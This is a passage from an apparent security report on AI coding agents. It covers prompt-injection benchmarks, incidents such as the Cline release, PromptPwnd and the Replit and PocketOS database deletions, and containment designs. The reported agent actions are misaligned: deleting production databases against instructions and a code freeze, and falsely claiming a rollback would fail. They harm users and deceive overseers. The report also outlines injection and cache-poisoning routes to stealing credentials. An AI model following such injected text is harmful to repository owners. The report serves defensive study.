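Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a competition with many more attackers. The security company Gray Swan ran it with support from the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI companies. The 464 participants could not see the names of the 13 models they attacked. They made about 272,000 attempts, and 8,648 succeeded.

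The success rate of injection attacks ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Coding scenarios had the lowest rate, 2.51%, compared with 3.13% for agents that operated a graphical interface and 4.82% for agents that used other tools.

Attackers can eventually break many scenarios even when only a small share of their attempts succeed. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5 and succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35.1%). Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, they succeeded at least once in all 37.

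Participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to produce, which few real attackers would, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for a single turn. But in most scenarios success also required the agent to conceal the attack in its final answer, which made it harder. Concealment matters less in a pipeline where nobody reads that answer, so the share of attempts that produced the harmful action is more relevant there. That share was about 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and between 1% and 3% for the most resistant models.

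The researchers also reran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model a workflow uses would therefore do best to prepare an attack against a resistant model. One template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

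### How far better models solve the problem

A model's general capability is a poor predictor of its resistance to prompt injection. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak, statistically non-significant link between the models' scores on a difficult science test and their resistance. The model's family mattered more, which suggests that training specifically against injection has an effect.

Vendors' more recent results show considerable progress. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Gray Swan benchmark figures from Anthropic's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model. The table also includes the figure for Fable 5 from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

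| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.8. If the 0.2% rate held in practice, an attacker who sent the same pull request to a thousand repositories could expect about two successes.

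The two GPT models score almost the same in this table, but OpenAI reports a large improvement between them. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against an automated attacker called GPT-Red, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of direct prompt injection. Both results may be correct, because the benchmarks use different attacks and a model trained against one kind may not resist others equally well. Each company also reported the comparison that favours its own model.

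Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success, but more slowly than they would if each attempt were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark that used very strong attacks. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the last two figures would be about 38% and 99%. Attacks evidently succeed quickly in some scenarios and keep failing in others. The Opus 5 figures come from a different test, so comparing them with these doesn't measure the progress between the two models.

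The agent's surroundings also make a large difference. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's February 2026 system card, reports that all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. The agency Digital Applied (2026) cites a coding result from the June system card, in which attackers who adapted to the model's responses succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. Attacks on a later model than Opus 4.6 may have succeeded only because the test was different, but they show that a success rate of zero in one test is little guarantee of security.

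Some of the best results are for the whole product, not the model alone. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's browser tests, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios with auto mode on. Auto mode reviews the agent's actions and scans incoming text for hidden instructions. Without it, the attack success rate was 3.7%, higher than the 0.93% for Sonnet 5. If each scenario counts as one trial, the upper bound of the Wilson interval for 0 successes in 129 trials is 2.9%.

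An attack designed for a particular product may succeed much more often. SnipVote's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a post on Willison's website, reports one that got past auto mode about 80% of the time. The summary is weak evidence for the exact rate, but it is a reason not to assume the browser result holds for coding agents.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's latest model, Claude Opus 5.5, did at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test in the report. But when Anthropic tested it as an agent without the usual additional safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. That could matter for context files, because when a harness loads a stranger's file as the owner's guidance, an injection in that file becomes close to a direct request. A model that resists hostile text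 in a web page or a pull request may still follow it there. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had this weakness in GitInject, and a low score on a general injection benchmark does not rule it out in a newer model.

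## Reported incidents and disclosed vulnerabilities

Isbarov and colleagues attacked only repositories they had created. Information about failures elsewhere comes from companies' post-mortems, news reports and security researchers' disclosures, which mix actual losses with attacks that have only been shown to be possible. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) separates the two in a catalogue of 487 events that became public between 2022 and 5 September 2026.

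### Realized harm and demonstrated capability

The registry classifies a record as realized harm only if a real person or organisation suffered a consequence. An attack that works on a live product but harms nobody is classified as a demonstrated capability. In June 2025, for example, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, pass data to an outsider. The registry lists this attack as a demonstrated capability because nobody documented harm to a customer.

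| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Observed attack or attempt | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability reported to the vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| All | 487 | 184 |

Overall, 38% of the records in the catalogue involve realized harm, but that figure mostly reflects how many records of each kind it contains. If researchers published another hundred harmless demonstrations, the share would fall to 31%, even though agents would be no safer.

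The mix of record types also distorts comparisons between levels of autonomy within the registry. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action, harm occurred in 8% of those about assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous systems. But 33 of the 59 records about fully autonomous systems describe observed attacks or accidents, compared with 7 of the 83 about assistants. The other records in both groups are vulnerability reports and demonstrations, which almost never involve harm. When Kumar and colleagues gave each level of autonomy the same mix of events across the full catalogue, the shares involving harm no longer showed a clear trend: 42% for assistants, 41% for agents that need approval, 34% for semi-autonomous systems and 45% for fully autonomous ones.

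A case report can show how a failure happened but not how often such failures happen, because nobody knows how many agents did similar work without trouble. Safeguards that work also attract little attention, and for 390 of the 487 records the sources do not establish whether a safeguard worked. One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records mentioned above, none of them with realized harm, so a single prolific author can noticeably change the totals.

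The people who publish these cases often have a financial interest in them. Kumar and colleagues disclose as a conflict of interest that their employer sells security products for agents. Security companies that find vulnerabilities usually sell a way to find or prevent them, while a company whose product failed has reason to stress how limited the damage was. Technical details that both sides confirm are therefore more reliable than either side's description of the scale of the problem.

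By the registry's definition, the main cases fall into two groups:

| Case | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent deletes a live database | July 2025 | Harm, no attacker |
| PromptPwnd, a flaw in workflows including Google's | December 2025 | Demonstrated |
| Unauthorised release of Cline | February 2026 | Harm, with an attacker |
| A Cursor agent deletes PocketOS's database | April 2026 | Harm, no attacker |
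| Weak access checks in Claude Code's GitHub action | Published June 2026 | Demonstrated |
| Access to sensitive files through the same action | Published June 2026 | Demonstrated |

### The unauthorised Cline release

Cline is a coding agent available as an editor extension and as a command-line program. On 17 February 2026, somebody used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorized version of the command-line program, 2.3.0, on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives the company's account.

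The vulnerability began with a workflow that Cline added on 21 December 2025 to sort new issues. It called Claude Code's action, admitted every GitHub user and let Claude run shell commands. The workflow's token could read the repository and edit issues but could not change the code, and the only other secret in the job was the key for Anthropic's service. That looks like a modest amount of authority. The route to the publishing credentials depended on several assumptions about the rest of the repository:

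| Part of the setup | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|
| The issue's title went into Claude's prompt | Claude would treat a stranger's title only as something to sort |
| Claude could run shell commands | It would run only those needed for sorting |
| The sorting workflow shared a cache with the nightly release workflow | Files in the cache came from trustworthy runs |
| The nightly workflow held publishing credentials | Only code that the maintainers trusted would run there |
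| Those credentials also worked for normal releases | A credential for test versions carries less risk |

A cache stores files, such as downloaded packages, so that later runs can start faster. On GitHub, any workflow in a repository can use the cache, even one whose file never mentions caching. An outsider who gained control of the sorting job could therefore influence the release job, which had much greater authority. Running the agent without permission to edit issues, as the Codex labeller does, would not by itself have closed this route, because the sorting and release jobs would still have shared the cache. The release job also had to be prevented from loading anything that outsiders could influence.

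Security researcher Adnan Khan, who discovered the flaw, describes it in *Clinejection*, published under the name adnanthekhan. He tested the first part of the attack on a copy of the repository with Claude Opus 4.5, the model Cline used, and it followed the injected instruction in every attempt. The same model had resisted nearly every attempt in the Gray Swan competition, but an attacker needs only one wording that works. Cline's workflow also put the issue title directly into the prompt, next to the maintainers' instructions, and gave Claude a shell, so it could act on instructions in the title.

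It is less certain that the thief used this route, although nobody disputes that the stolen npm credential was used. Khan found failures in the nightly workflow between 31 January and 3 February that suggest somebody had tampered with the cache, but he could not confirm how they got in. Rizwan presents the sorting workflow as the explanation without identifying an issue that the attacker opened. A later investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, concludes that the attacker found Khan's public test before Khan published his findings and used the same injection. This is the most likely explanation, though the investigator relied partly on Claude Code to reconstruct the events.

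Cline had several chances to prevent the release. Khan reported the flaw through GitHub's private channel on 1 January, then tried email and a direct message to the chief executive, but got no substantive answer. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes.

The company then tried to replace its publishing credentials. It succeeded for the two registries that carry its editor extension, but for npm it deleted the wrong token. The management page showed no active tokens, so the developers believed they had finished. On 10 February, an anonymous person told Khan that they had working credentials, and he passed the warning on to Cline. The company replied the next day that all the old tokens were invalid. On 17 February, somebody used the npm token it had failed to delete.

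The release contained the ordinary Cline program plus a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program users had not requested. According to Rizwan, no malicious code reached users and nobody took their data. A researcher at the security company Endor Labs, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), also considered the overall impact low, partly because the installation did not start OpenClaw's background service. The low impact reflects what the attacker chose to install, since they could have used the same credential to distribute a program that stole passwords.

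Likhith (2026) writes in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* that StepSecurity, another security company, detected the release through its monitoring system at 11:40 UTC. That was 14 minutes after publication, according to Cline's timeline, but users could still install the version for about eight hours before Cline published a clean replacement and revoked the token.

Cline removed its AI sorting workflows and stopped using the cache in workflows that handle publishing credentials. It also replaced its permanent npm token with proof of identity that GitHub issues for each release, so there is no lasting npm credential to steal. Staff must now test that an old credential has stopped working instead of relying on a management page. Rizwan says any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell access.

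### The Replit database deletion

Replit hosts applications and provides an agent that builds them from users' descriptions. In July 2025, the agent deleted the live database while Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was using Replit to build an application. SaaStr reported the loss of 1,206 records about executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

The agent could run commands on the database because it needed a database for development. At the time, applications on Replit used the same database for development and for live customer data, which Lemkin did not know. Any command the agent ran while testing could therefore change real records.

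Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the live system, and had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. The platform did not enforce the freeze. SaaStr writes that Replit's design made a true freeze impossible, so the agent had the same access during the freeze as before it.

The agent then stated that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the data, would not work. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the records. According to Fortune (2025), the agent also said, when questioned, that it had panicked after a database query returned nothing. The model generated that explanation after the event, so it is weak evidence of the cause. The false statement about the rollback mattered more in practice, because a user who believed it might have given up on data that still existed.

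Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a planning mode in which the agent cannot change anything. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that the separation started as a beta feature. According to Replit's documentation, the two kinds of database now run on different infrastructure, so the company did make the most important repair. SaaStr doubts that the planning mode can enforce a freeze, since it depends on the user staying in that mode.

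### The deletion of PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, the date given in AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database, which was on Railway, a cloud platform.

The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When it encountered a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent's instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them.

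PocketOS had separated testing from production, which Replit had not done for Lemkin, but a credential on the developer's machine gave access to both. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the agent found this credential, an access token that covered everything in the customer's account. Railway also offered tokens limited to one project or environment, but Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious.

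Railway had another safeguard that did not apply to the agent. A person who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a deletion request sent through the API took effect immediately. Abdelwahab points out that the API had always worked this way for deployment scripts, so a headless run with the same token could have caused the same loss.

The deletion also removed access to the volume's backups. Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* summarises his criticism that the platform, Railway, kept the backups on the same volume as the live data and let one request delete both without confirmation. Abdelwahab says that the deletion made the backups look unavailable on the website and that Railway also keeps separate off-site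 copies for disasters.

Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage, during which PocketOS began to reconstruct its data by hand. Railway first indicated that it could not recover the database but later restored it, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Early reports that describe the database as permanently lost are therefore out of date.

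Railway (2026) reports its main repair in its change log of 1 May, which extends the 48-hour retention of deleted volumes to the API. The company also delays the deletion of backups and plans to make the scope of each token clearer. Abdelwahab claims that the same problem cannot happen again. That is reasonable for an accidental volume deletion noticed within two days, but a token with access to a whole account can be used to do other damage, and a weekend job might go unchecked for longer.

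His article also promotes Railway's own agent and its tool server for outside agents, and says the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. A fixed set removes some dangerous actions, but an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project.

Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. The deletion required both the model's decision and the platform's design, but the design was easier to correct. Railway changed its API within a week, and the change protects customers whichever model they use. When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, it had found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

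Many security tests would miss both database deletions. InjecAgent, one of the simulators that Isbarov and colleagues examined, has 1,054 test cases. Kumar and colleagues point out that all of them begin with an attacker's instruction. Their own registry contains 92 failures with no attacker, including destructive commands like the ones that deleted these databases. An agent could resist every injection in a test like InjecAgent and still delete a database because it misunderstood an error.

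### PromptPwnd

In December 2025, the security company Aikido described a pattern it called PromptPwnd, in which text from outsiders reaches an agent that holds powerful credentials. In *PromptPwnd*, Daelman demonstrated it on a workflow from Google's Gemini CLI repository. The workflow sorted new issues, and its agent had access to the model's API key, a Google Cloud credential and a repository token that could change code, issues and pull requests.

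Google's developers had placed the issue's text in environment variables, a defence used for scripts. They wrongly assumed it would also work for prompts, and the model followed an instruction in the text. The agent also had permission to edit public issues, so it could publish a credential there.

Daelman tested the attack in a private copy with test credentials and obtained no valid Google tokens, so it counts as a demonstration under the registry's definition. The article describes the work as the first confirmed real-world demonstration that prompt injection can compromise a CI/CD pipeline. "Real-world" accurately describes the workflow's design, but not the test setting. Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report.

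Aikido also states that the pattern affects at least five Fortune 500 companies. CyberScoop reports that Aikido withheld some of its evidence while it worked with affected firms to fix the flaws. Withholding details of an unfixed flaw is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from verifying the number or judging how serious each case was. The article recommends Aikido's own scanner, although the company also released free detection rules. The later scan by Wang and colleagues is better evidence of how widespread the pattern is.

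Daelman also reports that his team could almost always obtain a privileged repository token if maintainers let every user start Claude Code's action. This was true even when the workflow did not insert the outsider's text into the prompt and Claude fetched it with its own tools. The finding supports the concern that giving an agent only an issue number does not make the outsider's text safe, since the agent still reads it.

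He considers a Codex workflow vulnerable only if its maintainers have both allowed all users and weakened a separate setting that limits the agent's privileges on the runner. Wang and colleagues still counted Codex's own labeller as exploitable in their scan, because that setting can protect credentials but can't ensure that labels are accurate.

### Access checks in Claude Code's GitHub action

The flaws in Claude Code's action show how a restrictive default can fail. The action normally admits only users with write access to the repository. In *Poisoning Claude Code*, RyotaK (2026) of the security company GMO Flatt Security found that the action's access check also admitted every GitHub App, a type of automated account, regardless of its permissions.

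Anthropic's check treated every app as one that the repository's administrator had installed. But an app can open an issue in a public repository without being installed there. An outsider could therefore use an app to get text into some workflows that were meant to read only trusted people's requests. Workflows triggered by a mention of Claude in a comment also checked that the user was human, so the flaw did not affect them directly.

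The flaw could have caused extensive damage because the action's default credential can change a repository's code and workflow files. Anthropic ran a similar workflow in the action's own repository, so an attacker who took over that repository could have altered the action and reached the projects that use it. Most of those projects would have received the altered version automatically, because only a minority pin the action to an exact commit. RyotaK demonstrated the access with a test commit but does not report any harm from this flaw.

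RyotaK found a separate problem in Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues. The workflow was open to every user, and was safe only if permission to edit issues couldn't cause serious harm. He objects that this permission also lets someone change or delete other people's issues, and that the job must hold a model key, which is itself valuable. The action also published a summary of Claude's work on a page that anyone could read, so a credential could leak without any special network access.

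Permission to edit issues could also help an outsider gain broader permissions. If a second workflow with more permissions accepted an issue because a maintainer had opened it, an outsider could change the text before the agent read it. The workflow checked who had created the issue but not who had last edited it, so it would accept the altered text.

Anthropic fixed the check on apps four days after the report and the other problems over several months. By default, the action now rejects apps and no longer publishes the summary. It also ignores issues and comments edited after the workflow has started. Anthropic removed secrets from the environment of programs that Claude starts and restricted a GitHub command that could have sent data elsewhere. Version 1.0.94 contains the fixes.

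Anthropic rated the vulnerabilities 7.8 out of 10 ("high") on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System and paid RyotaK $4,800 in total. The rating and payment are good confirmation that the flaws were real, but they don't show how many repositories an attacker could have taken over in practice.

RyotaK still advises against admitting every user, even with few permissions. He says he has reported around 50 separate ways to get past Claude Code's permission system and run arbitrary commands. The number deserves some caution, because the article does not list them and his employer sells penetration tests and an automated security reviewer. If it is even roughly right, an operator should not rely on permission rules alone to contain an agent that reads strangers' text, since the harness that enforces those rules can have bugs.

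### Sensitive files on the runner

On 5 June 2026, four days after RyotaK's article, Microsoft disclosed another flaw in the same action. An attacker who had influenced the agent might use its file-reading tool to reach sensitive files on the runner. Reading files is risky on a machine that stores credentials, because a read can put a secret into the agent's context and any later message can leak it. Permission systems often treat reading as safe because it changes nothing.

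OffSeq's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world*, a third-party summary, says that Microsoft reported the flaw privately and Anthropic mitigated it. The summary rates the severity as low and notes that secrets could be exposed only under specific conditions. It presents its assessment as AI analysis, so the rating is less authoritative than one from Anthropic or Microsoft would be. RyotaK's findings were rated 7.8, but the difference may be due as much to the different assessors as to the different flaws.

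### How quickly maintainers repaired the flaws

The time between a private report and a repair varied from days to months:

| Flaw | Reported | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Google's issue-sorting workflow | 2025 | Within 4 days |
| Claude Code's action, check on apps | 12 January 2026 | 16 January 2026, after 4 days |
| Claude Code's action, example workflow | 17 January 2026 | In several rounds, February to April 2026 |
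| Cline's issue-sorting workflow | 1 January 2026 | 9 February 2026, after 39 days |
| PraisonAI's copy of a Claude workflow | 11 August 2025 | 16 December 2025, after 127 days |

GitHub Security Lab found that PraisonAI, an open-source project, inserted the title and body of an issue directly into a script. This was ordinary script injection. The text could run as code whether or not Claude followed instructions in it, so a model more resistant to malicious instructions would not have prevented it.

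Five cases are too few to establish that large vendors respond faster, and people who find vulnerabilities have more reason to describe a slow response in detail than a prompt one. Cline's 39-day delay still did harm. If the suspicious failures Khan found mark the theft, it happened a month after his report, and Cline could have prevented it by removing one workflow in that time.

Cline added its workflow after Aikido had described PromptPwnd earlier that month, and Khan notes that Cline's configuration exactly matched the published description. Anthropic's example contained the same permissive setting, and RyotaK believes that many repositories copied the setting from it.

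Fixes to an action only partly protect the repositories that use it. A project that follows the action's current version gets new defaults automatically, but a workflow file copied from an old example still lets any user trigger the action until the project's maintainers edit the file.

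## Containment practices and the tests of them

Containment limits the damage when an agent does the wrong thing, whether because of an attacker, a misread request or some other mistake. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, recommends treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing limits outside it, much as an operating system does with programs. These limits also apply to failures that involve no attacker, such as the two database deletions.

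Most containment practices rest on engineering judgement and past incidents. Isbarov and colleagues tested some of them by repeating their attacks with countermeasures in place.

### GitInject's countermeasure results

Isbarov and colleagues scored each countermeasure by how many of nine attacks still succeeded and how many of five ordinary review tasks the agent could still do. The nine attacks arrive through pull requests. The researchers left out their other two, which arrive through issues, because none of these countermeasures affects that route. The review tasks include finding a vulnerability in a proposed change and noticing outdated documentation. The researchers ran every scenario five times.

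| Countermeasure | Attacks that succeed | Ordinary tasks that work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Repository token not stored with the working copy | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Restricted tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Markdown files removed from the working copy | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Author filter: the agent runs only for trusted authors | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Agent can advise but not merge | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
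| Recommended set: token, tool and Markdown measures | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Recommended set plus the author filter | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |

The token measure is a one-line setting in the checkout step, `persist-credentials: false`. It stops three attacks that steal the repository token, but not the theft of Gemini's model key, which the checkout step never stored. No task failed because of it in this test, so Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every repository that uses the standard checkout step, with or without an agent. But all five tasks are reviews, and a workflow whose later steps push code would have to give those steps the token in another way.

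Restricting the agent's tools, mainly by removing shell commands, stopped all the credential thefts in the suite but also disabled the one ordinary task that needs a shell. It had no effect on the four attacks that mislead the reviewer, because these succeed when the agent leaves something out of its comment.

Removing Markdown files stops the six attacks that use a context file. It also prevents the agent from reading legitimate documentation, and it requires knowing which files a harness loads instructions from. Gemini's program also loads custom commands from TOML files, and Claude Code's action supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. Isbarov and colleagues did not test these as attack routes, but they warn that any fixed list of files will become incomplete as vendors add features. A workflow could instead exclude all agent configuration in the contributor's branch and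 load the maintainers' copy from the main branch. This would keep the project's guidance available, but the researchers did not test it.

Two attacks remain possible under the recommended set of practices. In one, the pull request's text persuades the agent to approve a flawed change. In the other, a very long pull request runs up the owner's bill. Neither requires a credential, a shell or a context file. In the main experiment, the persuasion attack worked only on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, so a more resistant model might stop it. The billing attack worked on every model the researchers tried, including Claude Opus 4.7.

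The author filter's score of zero partly reflects the choice of attacks. All nine come from outsiders' pull requests, and the filter prevents the agent from running on any of those, however weak the rest of the workflow is. It does not protect against a malicious context file that somebody merged earlier, or an attacker who has taken over a trusted contributor's account.

How much is lost to the filter also depends on the project. In the test, the filter meant losing one task out of five, but a project that receives most of its changes from outsiders would lose most of its automatic reviews.

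The score of 9 out of 9 for advice-only permissions is too harsh in one respect, because it doesn't reflect that the agent can no longer merge a bad change by itself. The scoring measures only whether the original attack worked, and a misleading review still counts as a success.

The fractions come from five tasks and nine chosen attacks, so they show which measure covers which attack, but not how often an attack would succeed against repositories in general.

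### Limits on who can start a run

An author filter is one of several controls on who can start an agent. The default settings of the Claude Code and Codex actions also restrict this, and Wang and colleagues found far fewer exploitable workflows among projects that use those defaults. These controls also protect the budget, since GitHub's *Example* for open-source maintainers points out that anyone can open an issue or pull request and so start a run that uses up tokens.

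A project that wants outside contributions can require a maintainer's approval before each outsider's workflow runs. Isbarov and colleagues did not score this option. If the maintainer withholds approval, the agent never starts and every attack fails. Once the maintainer approves the run, the earlier results apply, because approval does not change the agent or the contribution. The protection therefore depends on how well the maintainer inspects the contribution before approving it.

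### Credentials

A narrow credential limits what an agent can do even when every other control has failed. PocketOS lost its database because a token on the developer's machine covered the whole account. A token for the test environment alone could not have deleted the production volume. The drawback is mostly effort, because somebody has to work out which permissions each job needs, and a job that lacks one will fail. Ogenrwot and colleagues examined workflows triggered by issues and comments and found that only 19% declared what the repository token could do.

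Short-lived credentials limit the harm from theft. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends starting each sandbox with few or no credentials and adding only those the task needs, ideally from a broker that issues short-lived tokens on request. The npm token that Cline failed to revoke would have been useless to the thief if it had expired after each release. Expiry does little to prevent misuse during the run itself, because an agent can delete a database within seconds of receiving a valid token.

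Keeping a secret out of the agent's reach protects it better than asking the agent not to reveal it. A proxy can hold the model key and add it to requests after they leave the agent's container, so the container never holds the key. None of the tests described here isolates the benefit of short-lived tokens or proxies. The case for both rests on how they work and on the incidents of stolen or misused credentials.

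### File and network sandboxes

NVIDIA's red team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses, considers three sandbox controls mandatory:

- Block network connections except to known destinations, which makes it harder to send data out or take remote control of the machine.
- Block writing outside the project folder, because some files elsewhere run automatically when a user opens a terminal.
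- Block changes to the agent's own configuration, including context files, hooks and tool-server settings, wherever the files are.

NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce these limits. A harness can inspect a command before it starts, but it can't monitor what the resulting program does.

The third rule, under which NVIDIA accepts only manual changes to configuration files, conflicts with some useful automation. In `dotnet/runtime`, an agent proposes changes to the instructions for later agents, and maintainers review them before merging. This breaks the rule as written but still serves its purpose if the agent can't change the instructions currently in force.

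NVIDIA also recommends a virtual machine with its own kernel, the core of the operating system. Containers and the sandboxes built into macOS and Linux share the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw could let a program escape. Virtual machines take longer to start, but NVIDIA considers the delay modest compared with the time spent on model calls. Destroying the environment after each task prevents old credentials and code from accumulating.

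The guidance gives no measurements of how often these controls stop an attack. It also leaves out the harm an agent can do through its answers, such as an inaccurate review.

A sandbox can reduce approval prompts as well as the damage an agent does. According to Wiesen, an engineer on the Codex team, Codex originally had no sandbox on Windows, so users had to choose between approving nearly every command and giving it full access.

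### GitHub Agentic Workflows: separating reading from writing

GitHub Agentic Workflows is the most complete public design for unattended agents among those described here. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) starts from the assumption that the agent will try to read and change things it should not. An ordinary GitHub job has no internal boundaries against this, because every step shares the same machine and can reach the same credentials. The design therefore divides the work into stages with different permissions. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes the stages in detail:

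1. **Compile the workflow.** The compiler checks the settings in the Markdown file and pins each action to an exact commit. In strict mode, it rejects write permissions for the agent and network rules that use wildcards.
2. **Check the trigger and clean the input.** A job checks the role of the person who started the run. A sanitiser then removes links to untrusted sites and hidden control characters, and shortens very long text.
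3. **Run the agent.** The agent works in a container with read-only access to GitHub. All its web traffic passes through a firewall with a list of permitted sites. The model key is in a separate proxy and the credentials for tool servers are in a separate gateway.
4. **Record proposed changes.** The agent can't post a comment or open a pull request itself. It submits a request to a component called safe outputs, which stores the request until the agent has finished.
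5. **Check the proposals.** Fixed rules limit the kind and number of changes and remove secrets or unwanted links. A second agent, with no write access, looks for leaked credentials and malicious code. If it objects, the workflow stops before anything has changed.
6. **Apply the changes.** Separate jobs carry out the approved requests, each with only the permission it needs. The job that adds labels can edit issues but not code.

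This arrangement extends the two-job split in the Codex labeller. An agent under an outsider's control can still make a bad request, but it can't exceed the limits on that type of request. GitHub also keeps logs at the firewall, the model proxy and the tool gateway so maintainers can reconstruct what happened.

Pinning an action keeps out tampered versions, but it also keeps out fixes. A project that had pinned an old version of Claude Code's action would have kept that version's weak access check until a maintainer updated the pin. Someone therefore has to update pins regularly and read the changes.

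The design has other drawbacks. A coding agent needs compilers and other programs, so GitHub gives it read-only access to the runner's files, except for selected hidden folders, instead of an empty machine. The agent finishes before anything is written, so it can't check the effect of one change before deciding on the next. The second agent adds time and another model bill.

Some protections are weaker than they appear. GitHub's diagram describes the cleaned input as "Safe for AI consumption", but the sanitiser doesn't remove a plain sentence that asks for a false label. By default, the second agent uses the same AI engine as the first, so the two may miss the same problems. GitHub also warns against relying on the model proxy to authenticate requests from code inside the agent's container. That code can't read the key, but it may still be able to use the model at the owner's expense.

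The two documents contain no attack success rates. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) was still a working draft on 1 October, so its details may change.

### Reading too much

Limits on what an agent can write do not prevent leaks if the agent can read confidential material and is allowed to publish text. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes a case, found by Noma Security in July 2026, in which a workflow could read private repositories and comment on public issues. Commenting was a permitted type of output, so the fix is to narrow what the agent can read.

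GitHub also offers an "integrity filter" that selects what an agent sees by how far the project trusts the source. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* ranks merged code highest, followed by content from project members, then other contributors, and finally newcomers and blocked users. GitHub Next suggests that a code-review agent see only merged material, while a labelling agent also see issues from people who have contributed before. A maintainer can promote a newcomer's issue with a label or an emoji reaction.

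The filter uses a model called decentralised information flow control, which attaches two sets of tags to each item. Secrecy tags, *S*, record where confidential data came from, and integrity tags, *I*, record how trustworthy it is. An agent may read an item if

S(item) ⊆ S(agent) and I(item) ⊇ I_min(agent)

where I_min is the lowest integrity the workflow accepts. For writing, the secrecy rule is

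S(agent) ⊆ S(destination)

An agent that has access to a private repository carries that repository's secrecy tag. A public issue lacks the tag, so the second rule would forbid the agent from writing there. The rule would have prevented the leak that Noma found. But when GitHub Next published its description, the system recorded secrecy tags but did not yet enforce the rule, and GitHub Next states that the filter can't stop leaks between repositories.

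*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks and classifies them all as the same kind of failure, in which information reached a place it should not have. The classification is the paper's own and was made after the fact, but it fits the GitHub case. Permissions that each look reasonable can together allow a workflow to leak information.

### People approve by habit

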